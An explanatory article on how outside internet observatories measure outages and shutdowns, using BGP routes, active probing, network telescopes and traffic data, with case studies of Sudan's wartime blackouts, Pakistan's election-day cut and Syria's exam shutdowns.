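# Watching internet connectivity in war zones and collapsed states from outside

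## What can be seen of a country's internet from abroad

An internet observatory is an organisation or project that continuously measures the internet and publishes the results. Most of this measuring needs no permission from the country concerned and no staff there. In places such as Sudan, Yemen, Syria and Myanmar, journalists, aid agencies and rights groups turn to observatories when a government cuts connections, a cable breaks or war destroys equipment. The best-known observatories include IODA, Cloudflare Radar, OONI, NetBlocks and RIPE Atlas. They look for failed or blocked connections. It is much less clear whether their data would also reveal something new, such as an AI system operating through a country's networks without the authorities' knowledge.

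### From a phone in Khartoum to a server in Europe

Suppose somebody in Khartoum uses a phone to open a web page stored on a server in Frankfurt. The phone first needs the server's address, so it sends the site's name to a resolver, a computer that translates names into addresses. The mobile operator usually provides one, though users can choose a public resolver such as Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1. Under IPv4, the older and still widespread addressing system, an address is 32 bits long and is written as four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 23.8.3.45.

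The phone also has an address, but usually not one that anyone abroad can reach. IPv4 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for the world's devices, so mobile operators in particular put many subscribers behind one public address. A gateway in the operator's network replaces the phone's private address with the shared public one in outgoing traffic, records which phone opened the connection, and reverses the swap for replies. Engineers call this carrier-grade NAT. Because of it, a server in Frankfurt may log a single address for hundreds of people in Khartoum, and an unsolicited test packet from abroad gets no further than the gateway.

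A prefix is a range of consecutive public addresses that a network announces as reachable through it. The number after the slash gives how many leading bits the addresses have in common. Addresses in 4.35.235.0/24 share the first 24 of their 32 bits, which leaves 8 bits free and makes 2^8 = 256 addresses. A /16 prefix holds 2^16 = 65,536 addresses, or 256 /24 blocks. The /24 block is the usual unit for counting how much of a network is reachable. CAIDA, a research group at the University of California San Diego, traces network paths to more than 10 million of them.

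An autonomous system (AS) is a network that one operator runs under one routing policy. Each has a number; AS30873, for example, is YemenNet. The mobile operator in Khartoum and the company that hosts the server in Frankfurt each have one too. Routers at the edges of these networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce their network's prefixes to its neighbours. The Sudanese operator probably has no direct link to the German host. It buys access from a larger network, called its upstream. The upstream adds its own AS number to the announcement and passes it on, as do the networks after it, until routers across the world have a route back to Khartoum.

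People tend to forget the return route. The request reaches Frankfurt through the upstream, and the server sends the page to the shared public address. If the operator has stopped announcing the prefix, or the upstream has stopped passing the announcement on, the reply has no route back. The phone may still show full signal strength, because the nearby mast still works.

The server's log records a time and a public address, but no country, so somebody has to look up the address in a database that assigns addresses to countries and regions. This geolocation is an estimate and can be wrong, because operators move blocks of addresses around and one gateway may serve subscribers in several provinces. Traffic from mobile networks can be harder to place than traffic from fixed lines, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), which is a problem where most people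 go online by phone.

### Where an outsider can measure

BGP announcements are partly public. Two projects, RouteViews and RIPE RIS, run route collectors that receive copies of the announcements from networks around the world. CAIDA's *Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA)* puts the number of contributing monitors at about 500. The collectors can record routes to networks in Khartoum without the cooperation of anyone there, but they don't record whether anyone is using those routes.

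Active probing tests connections closer to the users. A computer abroad sends small test packets to addresses in the country and records which ones answer. Servers at the Georgia Institute of Technology do this for a large part of the IPv4 address space in ten-minute rounds. Phones typically do not reply, so the method mostly tests fixed connections.

A network telescope is a range of unused addresses that receives packets but sends none. Every packet that arrives is unsolicited and comes from infected computers, misconfigured software or scans. Machines in most countries send such packets around the clock, so a sudden stop suggests that they have lost their connection. APNIC's *IODA* (2024), an article on the blog of the Asia-Pacific address registry, describes a telescope called ORION that covers about 500,000 unused addresses and records close to 10 gigabytes an hour. Small countries can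 send too few packets for the method to be useful, as was the case with Vanuatu.

Outages also show up in the server logs of companies such as Google and Cloudflare, which handle so many requests that a drop in traffic is visible when a country goes offline. Mozilla's *Growing darkness* (2026) describes a similar use of aggregated data from the Firefox browser. Server logs record what people do online, including on phones, but the companies decide what to publish. Google's public figures come at least two hours late and only as relative values.

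Volunteers inside the country can also run measurements on their own devices. These devices are behind any filters the censor has installed, so they can test whether a particular site or app opens. During a complete shutdown, however, they cannot send out their results. Test results from Tanzania stopped during the nationwide shutdown in late October 2025. M-Lab's *OMG User Guide*, written jointly by IODA, OONI and two other measurement groups, treats such a gap as indirect evidence of a shutdown, provided that the country normally supplies a steady volume of tests and that other data agree.

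Whether a country appears to be offline can depend on what observers measure. Two cyclones hit Vanuatu within days of each other in March 2023. APNIC reports that after the first, replies to test packets and the use of Google services fell while the routes stayed up, which suggests that operators had kept their core equipment running. Some routes disappeared only with the second storm. In Pakistan, the interior ministry ordered mobile networks shut down on election day in February 2024. Google's figures and the network telescope showed the shutdown most clearly, the test packets showed it only faintly, and IODA's software raised no alarm.

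### The five observatories

Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA) began at CAIDA and moved to the Georgia Institute of Technology in August 2021. It combines data from route collectors, active probing and a network telescope with Google's published usage figures.

Cloudflare Radar is the public dashboard of Cloudflare, an American company whose network delivers and protects other people's websites. The dashboard's data come from Cloudflare's own traffic and, in aggregated and anonymised form, from its 1.1.1.1 resolver.

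The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) is a nonprofit that has released free testing apps since 2012 and published more than two billion measurements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Each month, hundreds of thousands of volunteers run its app on their devices, on more than 3,000 networks in roughly 180 countries.

The technologist Alp Toker owns and runs NetBlocks, a private company in London. NetBlocks' *The Internet Observatory* refers to "measurement, classification and attribution techniques", a phrase that does not specify where on the network path the company measures. Other specialists have long pressed NetBlocks to explain its methods more fully.

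RIPE Atlas belongs to the RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. It relies on small hardware probes that volunteers connect to their own networks. According to the explainer *Internet Measurement*, there were about 12,000 probes in more than 3,600 autonomous systems in 2024.

### Outages and shutdowns

An outage is a loss of connectivity from any cause. A shutdown is an outage or restriction that somebody imposed on purpose. Tonga had an outage but not a shutdown in 2022, when a volcanic eruption damaged its only submarine cable and the whole country lost the internet. A government that blocks only WhatsApp has imposed a shutdown without causing an outage. OONI's tests can detect such a block, but IODA's signals cannot.

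Connectivity measurements do not establish whether an outage was a deliberate shutdown or an accidental failure. When Kenya lost connectivity during protests in 2024, internet providers blamed undersea cables, but the Internet Society considers a deliberate shutdown likely.

News reports on the scale of internet shutdowns usually quote a count by Access Now, a digital rights organisation that leads #KeepItOn, a coalition of more than 366 groups. Access Now defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes the internet or electronic communications inaccessible or "effectively unusable" for a specific population or place, often to control the flow of information. It counts only disruptions that last more than an hour and that it can attribute to a specific cause. It includes deliberate slowing and the blocking of messaging platforms, but it treats the blocking of news sites as censorship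 and does not count it. The definition covers network failures caused by airstrikes on civilian infrastructure, cyberattacks and fuel embargoes, as well as shutdowns ordered through operators.

Access Now's annual report, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Armed conflict triggered 125 of the 2025 shutdowns, in 14 countries. Myanmar had the most shutdowns, with 95, followed by India with 65. Sudan, Syria and Yemen had three each.

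Each entry in the count represents roughly one decision by one authority, whatever its technical result, so those threes should not be read as good news. Iraq's exam shutdowns in 2025 make up six entries but involved 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 in the Kurdistan region. A block that lasts for years adds one entry a year. The count does not otherwise reflect duration, which varies widely. The Internet Society recorded a regional shutdown in Al Hudaydah, Yemen, that began in September 2020 and lasted 523 days, while about 71 per cent of the shutdowns in its data were over within a day.

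The totals also depend on how easily shutdowns can be documented in each country. India's are high partly because courts require its authorities to publish shutdown orders. In Myanmar, Access Now believes the army has probably imposed hundreds of unrecorded local shutdowns in recent years. The totals are therefore minimums, and the size of the undercount varies by country.

A second tracker, run by the Internet Society, applies the same definition more narrowly. Its *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* counts a blocked service only if the block is nationwide and the service is among the country's ten most used. Each entry is also graded. An "acknowledged" shutdown has been admitted by a government or provider, a "confirmed" one has local reports supported by network measurements, and an "unconfirmed" one has local reports but insufficient or unclear technical evidence. The grade is more useful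 than the yearly total for judging a single claim.

### When nobody inside reports

When the Australian operator Optus's network failed in November 2023, the outage made headlines around the world, and data from abroad only added detail. In a war zone or a collapsed state, the usual sources fail. The regulator may answer to one of the warring parties, the operator may have lost its staff or be afraid to speak, and reporters cannot file without a connection. The people affected often cannot report the outage because they are offline. In late May 2026, more than eighty days into Iran's blackout, Mozilla wrote that almost no independent information was leaving the country.

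Even functioning states often do not acknowledge shutdowns. Outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only 33 per cent of the shutdowns that Rosson and Anthonio link to protests and political instability in 2025. Users may not realise that their access has been blocked either. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overt censorship, where users see a notice that a page is blocked, from covert censorship, where misleading error messages make a block look like a fault.

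Route collectors, network telescopes and company logs keep recording during a war or a state's collapse because they don't rely on reports from people in the country. They are weakest at detecting small, local events. A cut that affects one neighbourhood, a thinly populated district or only the mobile network may leave little trace in data from abroad, so the evidence has to come from people on the spot. Access Now writes that this evidence has also become harder to gather in Myanmar because of the crackdown on digital rights activists, scattered decision-making and the decay of the networks.

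## Detecting that networks have gone offline, with Sudan as the example

An observatory detects an outage by comparing a new measurement with the value it expected, called the baseline. IODA makes this comparison for countries, provinces and individual networks (autonomous systems), so a failure at one large operator can show up in several graphs at once. It sorts addresses by place using a commercial geolocation database, and by network using a CAIDA table of prefixes. The graph for a single network is often safer to quote because errors in the geolocation database do not affect it.

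### Counting routes

A route collector's peers are the networks that send it their route announcements. Every five minutes, IODA's software merges the announcements from RouteViews and RIPE RIS into one set of global routes. For each country and network, it then counts the /24 blocks that at least half of the peers have a route to, as APNIC explains.

Suppose an operator announces one /16 prefix, which holds 256 blocks, and the collectors have 500 peers. The operator's count is 256 as long as at least 250 peers have a route to the prefix. If a fault at its upstream leaves only 240 peers with a route, the count falls to zero, even though nearly half of the peers can still reach the operator. The rule prevents trouble at a few peers from looking like an outage in Sudan, but it also means the count doesn't change when a network loses its first few routes.

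A disruption in Sudan in September 2013 shows why it is better to count blocks than prefixes. At the lowest point, according to RIPE Labs' *Sudan internet disruptions*, three networks had vanished from the routing table, including Sudatel and SDN-Mobitel (now Zain), while three others, including MTN, still announced address space. Nearly all of the drop in prefixes came from SDN-Mobitel, which had been announcing 1,864. An operator can announce the same addresses as one large prefix or as hundreds of small ones, so the number of prefixes partly reflects how it has divided its address space.

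The number of visible blocks hardly changes from hour to hour, so a simple rule is enough to spot a drop. But routes can stay up while many customers are offline, as happened in Vanuatu after the first cyclone.

### Probing addresses

For active probing, IODA uses a version of Trinocular, a method that Quan, Heidemann and Pradkin (2013) developed at the University of Southern California. The name refers to the three possible states of a block of addresses: up, down or uncertain. Trinocular sends a small test packet to an address in the block and waits about three seconds for an answer.

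When a probe gets no answer, the whole block may be offline, or somebody may have switched off one laptop. Trinocular therefore uses past surveys of the internet to work out which addresses in a block have ever answered and how often they answer on average, which is the block's availability, A. If A is 0.6, a probe to a working block gets an answer 60 per cent of the time.

The program keeps a number between 0 and 1, written B(up), for its belief that the block is up. B(down) is 1 minus B(up). After each silence it calculates a new belief by Bayes' rule:

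B′(up) = P(silence | up) × B(up) ÷ [P(silence | up) × B(up) + P(silence | down) × B(down)]

P(silence | up) is the probability of silence if the block is up, which is 1 − A. Quan and colleagues set P(silence | down) at 1 − 0.99/256, or about 0.996, to allow for the occasional case in which a single router still answers although everything behind it is offline. The 0.99 comes from assuming 1 per cent packet loss.

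Suppose a block has an availability of 0.6, Trinocular's belief that the block is up is at its maximum of 0.99, and a probe gets no answer. The numerator of the formula is 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396, and the denominator is 0.396 + 0.996 × 0.01, or about 0.406. The new belief is 0.396 ÷ 0.406 = 0.975, so one unanswered probe lowers it only slightly.

Because the belief has become less certain, Trinocular immediately sends another probe. It continues until the belief falls below 0.1, when it classifies the block as down, or rises above 0.9, when it classifies the block as up, or until it has sent 15 probes. After four unanswered probes in a row the belief is 0.72, and after eight, which take less than half a minute, it is 0.06. In a block with an availability of 0.9, three unanswered probes are enough to classify it as down.

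An answer changes the belief much more than a silence does, because a disconnected block almost never answers. The formula is the same, with P(answer | up) = A and P(answer | down) = 0.99/256. A single answer after those eight silences would raise the belief from 0.06 to 0.91.

To test Trinocular, Quan and colleagues repeatedly disconnected four address blocks at their university at random times. Trinocular probes each block at least once per 11-minute round. It detected every outage that lasted at least one round, and its estimates of their length were off by at most half a round. It missed many shorter outages. IODA's rounds last ten minutes, so the start times it reports for outages are also approximate.

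These results apply only to blocks that Trinocular can judge. The method leaves out any block where fewer than 15 addresses have ever answered or where availability is below 0.1. In July 2012 it could judge 3.4 million of the 14.5 million routed /24 blocks, or 24 per cent. Most of the rest never answered. Baltra and Heidemann (2019) note in *Improving the Optics of Active Outage Detection (extended)* that such methods are accurate for most of the internet but inaccurate for sparsely occupied blocks.

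### Forecasting the telescope's count

The number of infected or misconfigured machines that send packets to a network telescope rises and falls with the working day, because people turn their devices off at night. A level that may be normal at three in the morning would therefore be alarming at noon. IODA's original telescope alarm did not adjust for this daily cycle and went off only when the signal fell below 25 per cent of its median over the previous seven days. This low threshold avoided constant false alarms but missed most outages.

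*Chocolatine* (Guillot, Fontugne and colleagues, 2019) replaces the fixed threshold with a forecast. It counts the different source addresses from a country or network that reach the telescope in each five-minute interval. Counting addresses instead of packets keeps one very active machine from dominating the result.

The program starts with ten weeks of past data, splits them into five two-week stretches and takes the median of the five at every point, so that one earlier outage does not distort the pattern. It then subtracts the value a week earlier from each value, which removes the daily and weekly rhythm. It uses recent values and forecast errors to forecast what remains, a technique called seasonal ARIMA. Each forecast has a range that should almost always contain the next value.

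The severity of an outage is d = (X̂ − X) ÷ (X̂ − L), where X̂ is the forecast, X the observed count and L the lower limit of the range. With a forecast of 400 addresses, a lower limit of 340 and an observed count of 250, d is 150 ÷ 60 = 2.5. Any value above 1 counts as an outage. During an outage, the program feeds its own forecasts back into the model in place of the observed counts. Otherwise, the model would soon treat the outage as normal.

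Chocolatine raises an alarm only when the number of addresses falls below its forecast. When Egypt came back online in February 2011 after a government shutdown, the number rose well above the forecast for several days because a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, was covertly scanning the internet. Chocolatine discarded those values as extremes and raised no alarm.

Guillot and colleagues tested the program on 130 series of measurements with documented outages between 2009 and 2018. It detected 90 per cent of the outages, with a false positive rate of 2 per cent. On a second set of outages, it flagged 1,193 five-minute intervals, compared with 71 for IODA's old rule. A day has 288 such intervals, so a 2 per cent false positive rate could produce five or six false alarms a day for a single network.

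The forecasts also need a median count above 20 addresses to work well. The count was that high in 128 out of 253 countries and territories but only 719 out of 61,639 autonomous systems, so the telescope is of little use for most individual networks.

### Combining the signals

IODA scores each suspected outage based on the gap between the expected and observed values. If several signals drop for the same country or network, it multiplies their scores. In an invented example where each signal is scored out of 100, a drop in routes scoring 50 and a drop in answers to probes scoring 80 would give a combined score of 4,000. The outages with the highest scores appear on a public dashboard, and staff check the most significant ones by hand before announcing them.

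Multiplying is a reasonable way to rank outages, since a fault in IODA's own probing computers would not also remove routes from the collectors. However, the combined score is not a probability, and the signals are not fully independent. If an operator's routes disappear, answers to probes have no way back, so the probing signal must fall too. The telescope's evidence is more independent because it does not rely on replies, and Guillot and colleagues point out that it can show packets still leaving a network that nobody outside can reach.

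A high score does not show the cause. In January 2024, the number of routes and probe responses from Papua New Guinea fell for almost a day during riots in the capital. APNIC had to use news reports to conclude that equipment damage was the likely cause, and it found no evidence that the government had ordered the outage.

### The first weeks of war in Sudan

War broke out on Saturday 15 April 2023 between the Sudanese Armed Forces and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Most of the figures for individual operators come from Cloudflare's traffic data. Belson's *Q2 2023 Internet disruption summary* gives the times for 2023, and Cloudflare's *Q1 2024 Internet disruption summary* covers the second wave of outages. Sudan is two hours ahead of UTC.

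| Operator | Offline in April and May 2023 (local time) | Offline in 2024 | Traffic began to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudatel (AS15706) | 23 April 03:00 to 24 April 17:00; 25 April 03:00 to 28 April 01:00 | 2 February | 11 February |
| MTN (AS36972) | 16 April 03:00 to 12:00; 27 April 20:00 to 29 April 02:00; from 5 May for several weeks | 2 February | Not by the end of March |
| Zain (AS36998) | About 10 hours on 24 April | 7 February | 3 March |
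| Kanar (AS33788) | 21 April 12:00 to 29 April 01:00; from 11 May for several weeks | Not listed | Not listed |

Sudan's internet traffic dropped by as much as 60 per cent on the first day of the war, and over the whole day it was 27 per cent below the previous Saturday, according to Cloudflare's *Effects of the conflict in Sudan on Internet patterns* (2023). The African Freedom of Expression Exchange (AFEX) notes that most other measurement tools showed no disruption. The two findings are compatible because people who flee or hide use the internet less even if it works. Cloudflare warns that some of the decline may reflect changed habits.

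MTN's outage the next day looked different. Its traffic fell by almost 90 per cent for about ten hours and then largely recovered. Reuters reported that MTN had received an order to cut its service and, a few hours later, an order to restore it. AFEX writes that the order to restore service did little for access because the power grid was failing. Cloudflare's figures suggest that the order worked at first, since MTN's next long outage did not begin until 27 April.

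The other operators failed one after another. Kanar had partial outages from 19 April and was almost entirely offline from 21 April. Sudatel followed on 23 April and Zain on 24 April. About a quarter of the country's usual traffic was still getting through on 23 April, when Cloudflare recorded a 74 per cent drop compared with two weeks earlier. The Internet Society's *Apagón nacional* therefore overstates the outage when it says Sudan was completely disconnected from the global internet by that date, and the same page dates Zain's failure to the following day.

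Routing data support the traffic figures for Sudatel. Cloudflare saw the largest bursts of BGP messages from Sudatel when its outage began and when its traffic returned. Routers send these messages both when routes vanish and when they reappear. On 10 May, IODA reported that Sudatel's routes and its responses to probes had both fallen. Together, these observations suggest that the trouble had reached the operator's core equipment or its links abroad, not just customers' phones and routers.

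A router that loses power stops announcing prefixes, just like one that an engineer has switched off, so the missing routes alone do not show that somebody withdrew them on purpose. On 5 May, both MTN and Sudatel announced that the power supply was failing and that they could not get fuel to their generators because of the fighting. The outages also spread to Chad, where providers buy much of their internet access through Sudatel.

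Reports of the same outage can differ on how long it lasted. Cloudflare's first report, published on 2 May, put Kanar's outage at 83 hours, while Belson's later summary put it at seven and a half days. Belson mentions a very brief, minor recovery late on 24 April, about 83 hours after the outage began, and Cloudflare may have treated this as the end in its first report.

### The blackout of February 2024

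On Friday 2 February 2024, Sudatel and MTN went offline within minutes of each other. Cloudflare put the start at 16:15 local time and IODA put it at about 16:30, according to a #KeepItOn coalition statement reprinted in Global Voices' *#KeepItOn in times of war* (2024). The 15-minute difference means little because measurements are made in rounds and IODA's time is approximate. NetBlocks' graphs also showed both operators at or near zero.

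The two networks had 53 and 21 per cent of the market, according to the Internet Society's *National shutdown*. Losing both therefore disconnected about three-quarters of the country's subscribers, unless they had another way online, such as a second SIM card or a Starlink satellite terminal. IODA reported that the country's connectivity signals had dropped and that MTN and Sudatel were severely disrupted, but it did not give separate results for routes, probes and telescope.

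Zain kept working at least partly for several more days. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan experiences widespread internet outage amidst war and accusation* (2024) reported on 5 February that Zain was still available in some areas. The article added that Zain had failed in Port Sudan the evening before but was back by morning, and that nobody had explained why it was faring better. Zain collapsed late on 6 February according to the coalition, or on 7 February according to Cloudflare.

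The coalition writes that the RSF shut down the switchboards of MTN and Sudani, Sudatel's mobile brand, but sabotaged Zain's equipment. Radio Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan* reports that the RSF controlled the main data centres of all three operators in Khartoum. If so, Zain was no better protected than the others, and it may have gone offline later simply because the RSF dealt with it later. No measurement can confirm that, but the delay makes it unlikely that a single accident, such as the failure of a cable all three shared, caused the whole blackout.

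Recovery was just as uneven. Sudatel's traffic began to return on 11 February. The next day, Sudan Tribune's *Sudan’s internet partially restored* (2024) reported that engineers had activated a backup data centre in Port Sudan, on the Red Sea coast, far from the RSF's positions in Khartoum. Users in several eastern and north-eastern cities were soon online again, but The New Arab's *Sudan's communication blackout ends as Sudani network restored* quoted a campaigner at Access Now as saying that traffic was still very low. Zain's service followed three weeks later.

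Some delay in a recovery graph is normal. When Optus restored its routers after its 2023 outage in Australia, its routes reappeared almost at once, but replies to probes took several hours to recover as customers' equipment reconnected. In Sudan, the delays lasted weeks because the operators had to replace or regain the core of their networks.

Published figures for the length of the blackout differ by a factor of ten. Access Now's *Human impact of internet shutdowns* describes it as lasting nearly ten days, while the Internet Society lists 107 days and 9 hours. The shorter period ends around when Sudatel's traffic started to come back, and the longer one ends in mid-May. Either figure needs a note on what had recovered by the end of that period.

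### Who cut the networks

Digital Rights Lab – Sudan, a local watchdog, reported on 4 February that its sources had confirmed that the RSF had taken over internet providers' data centres in Khartoum. The telecommunications regulator also accused the RSF. Zain's managing director, Al-Fateh Erwa, said the RSF had ordered the main data centre in Khartoum closed and demanded that the operators first restore service in Darfur, the western region where the RSF has much of its support.

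An RSF official told Sudan Tribune that his side had nothing to do with the blackout and blamed the army's military operations. He also accused the army of giving direct orders, months earlier, to cut communications in parts of Darfur, Kordofan, Khartoum and Al-Jazirah states. The #KeepItOn coalition says the RSF shut the networks down in retaliation for reports that the army had cut off Darfur for several weeks.

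Both accusations could be true, since the army may have cut off Darfur and the RSF the rest of the country. The measurements support the reported time and place of the failure. Two competing companies went offline almost simultaneously, and one of them, Sudatel, recovered once it had a working data centre outside Khartoum. This suggests that the failure was in the capital's data centres, because moving equipment to another city would not have fixed a broken international cable.

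The graphs would look the same whoever gave the order. The case against the RSF depends on its control of the buildings and on testimony from the operators and the watchdog. It is strong, though the regulator answers to the army's side and the state owns Sudatel. Sudan's exam shutdowns are much easier to attribute. In April 2026, *It's Exam Season in Sudan, and That Means Internet Shutdowns* (Mitchell, 2026) compared the daily drop in traffic with hours that MTN had announced in advance on government instructions.

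The February data provide little support for the RSF's claim about Darfur, because they show when whole operators failed, and a long blackout in one region may hardly change an operator's national total. Testing the claim would require measurements from Darfur itself for the preceding months, or the orders that the army allegedly sent.

### A shutdown that IODA missed

IODA's software failed to flag Pakistan's election-day shutdown of mobile networks, which came six days after Sudatel and MTN went offline. Pakistan's telecommunications authority had said that service would continue. Cloudflare recorded the shutdown at several mobile operators, including Jazz, Telenor and Zong, from 07:00 until 20:00 local time on 8 February 2024. Traffic took about nine more hours to return to its expected level.

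IODA's software had flagged an outage in Pakistan on 5 February, when the number of responses to probes fell sharply for a short time. IODA's staff found no direct evidence linking this to the election.

APNIC gives two reasons why IODA missed the outage. Phones rarely respond to probes, so the probing signal barely changed. IODA also had not yet introduced forecasts that account for the time of day and the day of the week, and under its older rules it treated the drops in Google's figures and the telescope's count as ordinary variation.

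The route count might not have helped either, because an operator can disconnect its mobile customers and leave every route in place. When Senegal suspended mobile internet access that same week, Cloudflare saw traffic at two operators fall sharply but no change in the addresses they announced.

Sudan depends heavily on phones too. In late April 2023, mobile devices accounted for 88 per cent of its traffic, the highest share in Cloudflare's ranking. IODA probably detected the blackout of February 2024 because the operators lost their data centres, which cut off much more than phone connections. If the RSF or the army had switched off only mobile data, IODA might not have raised an alarm in Sudan either.

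## Measuring how much traffic remains, with Syria's exam shutdowns as the example

Cloudflare Radar plots a traffic curve for each country from Cloudflare's own records. The curve includes traffic from phones, so it can reveal a shutdown that affects only mobile networks. It can also show how much traffic remains during an outage.

Researchers can check traffic curves against shutdowns in Syria, where for years the authorities cut the internet during school exams at hours they announced beforehand. The Internet Society's *Iraq and Syria Account for 85 Percent of Exam-Related Internet Shutdowns* counts 83 exam shutdowns in 2024, up from 75 in 2023. About 70 of the 83 were in Iraq and Syria.

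### From page views to a national curve

A browser loading a page sends a separate request for each piece of text, image or script. If the website uses Cloudflare, a Cloudflare server receives these requests and returns the data, so Cloudflare can measure traffic by counting requests or adding up bytes. One video may contain as many bytes as thousands of short text messages. If an operator slows its network until videos stall but text still loads, bytes therefore fall further than requests.

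Radar originally showed only bytes, and Cloudflare added request counts in August 2024. Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) explains that the company's quarterly reports use whichever graph shows an event better. This makes the illustrations clear, but one percentage in a report may measure bytes and another requests.

Cloudflare assigns each request to a country by geolocating the source address, and to an autonomous system by checking which network holds the address. Address sharing has little effect on request counts, because a hundred phones behind one public address still send a hundred phones' worth of requests. A network telescope would count them as one source.

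Radar normalises its public graphs by scaling each curve to its own highest point in the period shown. The curves for Sudan and Germany therefore reach the same height, although far more traffic comes from Germany. A reader can see that traffic fell by half, but not how many requests or people that half represents.

Measuring how much traffic remains also requires a baseline. Cloudflare's reports often use the same hour a week earlier, which works for a cable break but can fail in exam season. In 2024, Syria cut the internet from Sunday to Thursday for three weeks running, so a Sunday in the second week would be compared with another shutdown day. Long blackouts raise a similar problem. After Iran's 88-day blackout in 2026, traffic settled at roughly 59 per cent of its pre-shutdown level, according to Ohlsen in *Natural disasters and government interference*. Traffic had been at about the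 same level in February, between this blackout and an earlier one in January. With February as the baseline, Iran had already recovered.

### How Cloudflare's software flags a drop

Cloudflare's automatic alarms compare traffic with a forecast instead of the previous week's traffic. The method, which Cloudflare explained using data from August 2023, adds up traffic in 15-minute blocks and forecasts four blocks, or one hour, at a time.

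The software takes the 24 hours just before that hour as its reference and searches the preceding 28 days for the six 24-hour stretches that resemble it most. It measures resemblance by Euclidean distance:

d = √[(r₁ − p₁)² + (r₂ − p₂)² + … + (r₉₆ − p₉₆)²]

Here r₁ to r₉₆ are the traffic levels in the reference's 96 blocks, and p₁ to p₉₆ are those in the past stretch. A small d means the two stretches had similar traffic in nearly every quarter-hour. The forecast is the median of what followed the six best matches. Six values have two in the middle, and the software takes the lower one, which makes false alarms less likely. A public holiday looks like a weekend day in the data, so the software matches it to past weekends and lowers its forecast without needing a calendar.

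Suppose the six matches suggest levels of 90, 94, 98, 104, 106 and 110 for the next block. The forecast is 98. If the observed level is 49, the relative change is (49 − 98) ÷ 98 = −0.5, a drop of 50 per cent.

An alarm requires, first, that the gap be at least 10 per cent of the signal's normal range, measured between its 5th and 95th percentiles, so that a tiny dip at four in the morning does not count. Second, either all four blocks must fall short of the forecast by a set percentage, or the latest block must fall short by a larger one. Cloudflare gives 40 and 60 per cent as examples. A sudden rise in traffic does not set off an alarm.

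Repeated shutdowns could distort the forecast. HulumTele, an Iraqi provider, goes offline at the same hour day after day in exam season, and without a safeguard, software would treat the gap as normal within a few days. Cloudflare's software therefore doesn't update its reference while an anomaly lasts. It closes the event only after four hours without another anomaly, then replaces the affected values before using that day's data in later forecasts.

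At launch, the system covered about 700 countries and networks. It left out networks with less than 1 per cent of a country's estimated users, as well as places that sent traffic from too few addresses. Cloudflare chose to miss some outages to keep false alarms rare.

Cloudflare employees then check each alarm against other data. They mark it as verified if the drop appears there too and remove it if it does not. They add it to the separate list of outages only if they also have a likely cause, such as an operator's statement, a government order or news of a cable cut. Cloudflare acknowledges that this requirement keeps some of the disruptions it sees off the list. In a war zone, an outage that nobody explains may therefore appear only in the table of anomalies, and a count based on the outage list alone would make the country's internet look more reliable than it is.

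### Traffic that never touches Cloudflare

Cloudflare's web traffic data does not include many of the things people do online, such as watching YouTube videos, making WhatsApp calls and opening local sites that do not use the company's network. Iran reportedly limited its users to a domestic network during several shutdowns in June 2025. In the longest, traffic from Iran almost disappeared for more than two days, according to Belson's *Shutdown season*. People may still have used domestic sites during that time, so a curve near zero shows a loss of connections to the outside world, but not necessarily of all connections.

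Kentik, a network monitoring company, instead combines flow records from thousands of service-provider networks and cloud systems. In a flow record, a router notes the source, destination, time and size of an exchange, but not its content. The combined records can include traffic to any website or app, provided that it crosses one of the contributing networks.

During Sudan's coup on 25 October 2021, flow records showed when traffic to each operator stopped. Doug Madory, Kentik's director of internet analysis, reported in *Sudan internet goes down following military coup* (2021) that traffic to Zain and Sudatel stopped at about 04:25 local time and traffic to MTN at about 06:10. This gap of an hour and three-quarters between competing operators is hard to see in a national total, which would fall in two steps.

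Google's Transparency Report includes an index of how much each country uses Google's services. The index covers YouTube viewing, which Cloudflare's web data miss, but not traffic to other companies. The Internet Society found that a three-hour exam shutdown in Syria in 2023 appeared as a drop in Google's index, Cloudflare Radar and IODA's signals. This agreement is useful because Google and Cloudflare record different activities.

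### Syria's nationwide cuts

Syria was already cutting the internet for exams in the summer of 2016. CircleID's *Syria Shuts Down Internet to Prevent Cheating During National High School Exams* (2016) reported the ninth such outage since 31 July, on the day of a chemistry exam. Each outage lasted from about 4 to 8 a.m.

An engineer at the state operator, Syrian Telecom, using the pseudonym Mahmoud, later described how the first exam shutdowns of that year worked (Madory, 2025, *Keeping Syria connected during war*). In the hours before an exam, while couriers took the papers around the country, he ran commands that stopped Syrian Telecom's routers from announcing the country's routes abroad. Once the exam began, a second script restored the routes, and the authorities cut mobile data instead so that candidates could not use their phones.

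Syria still used the same two measures in 2024, but their hours now overlapped. According to the Internet Society, on 25 July the internet was scheduled to be off from 7:00 to 10:30 and mobile service from 9:00 to 10:30.

Withdrawing the routes blocked only the replies, so packets could still leave Syria. Madory writes that the authorities kept allowing outgoing traffic partly because a few important networks needed to keep sending.

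This lowered Cloudflare's count of web requests but raised its count of address lookups. Web traffic normally uses TCP, a protocol in which the two computers exchange three short messages before the browser requests a page. Without a return route, the exchange never finishes and Cloudflare logs no request. Address lookups at its 1.1.1.1 resolver mostly use UDP, a simpler protocol in which a device sends its query in a single packet. The query reached Cloudflare, but the answer never reached the device, so the device kept resending the query.

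Cloudflare's *Exam-ining recent Internet shutdowns in Syria, Iraq, and Algeria* (2024) covers the exams between 26 May and 13 June 2024. During the shutdowns, web traffic fell to zero and the number of announced prefixes fell to zero or close to it. DNS lookups over TCP, including the encrypted kinds, also dropped to zero, but lookups over UDP shot up. Queries for facebook.com followed the surge most closely, presumably because phones kept trying to refresh an app. More queries to the resolver therefore did not mean that more people were online.

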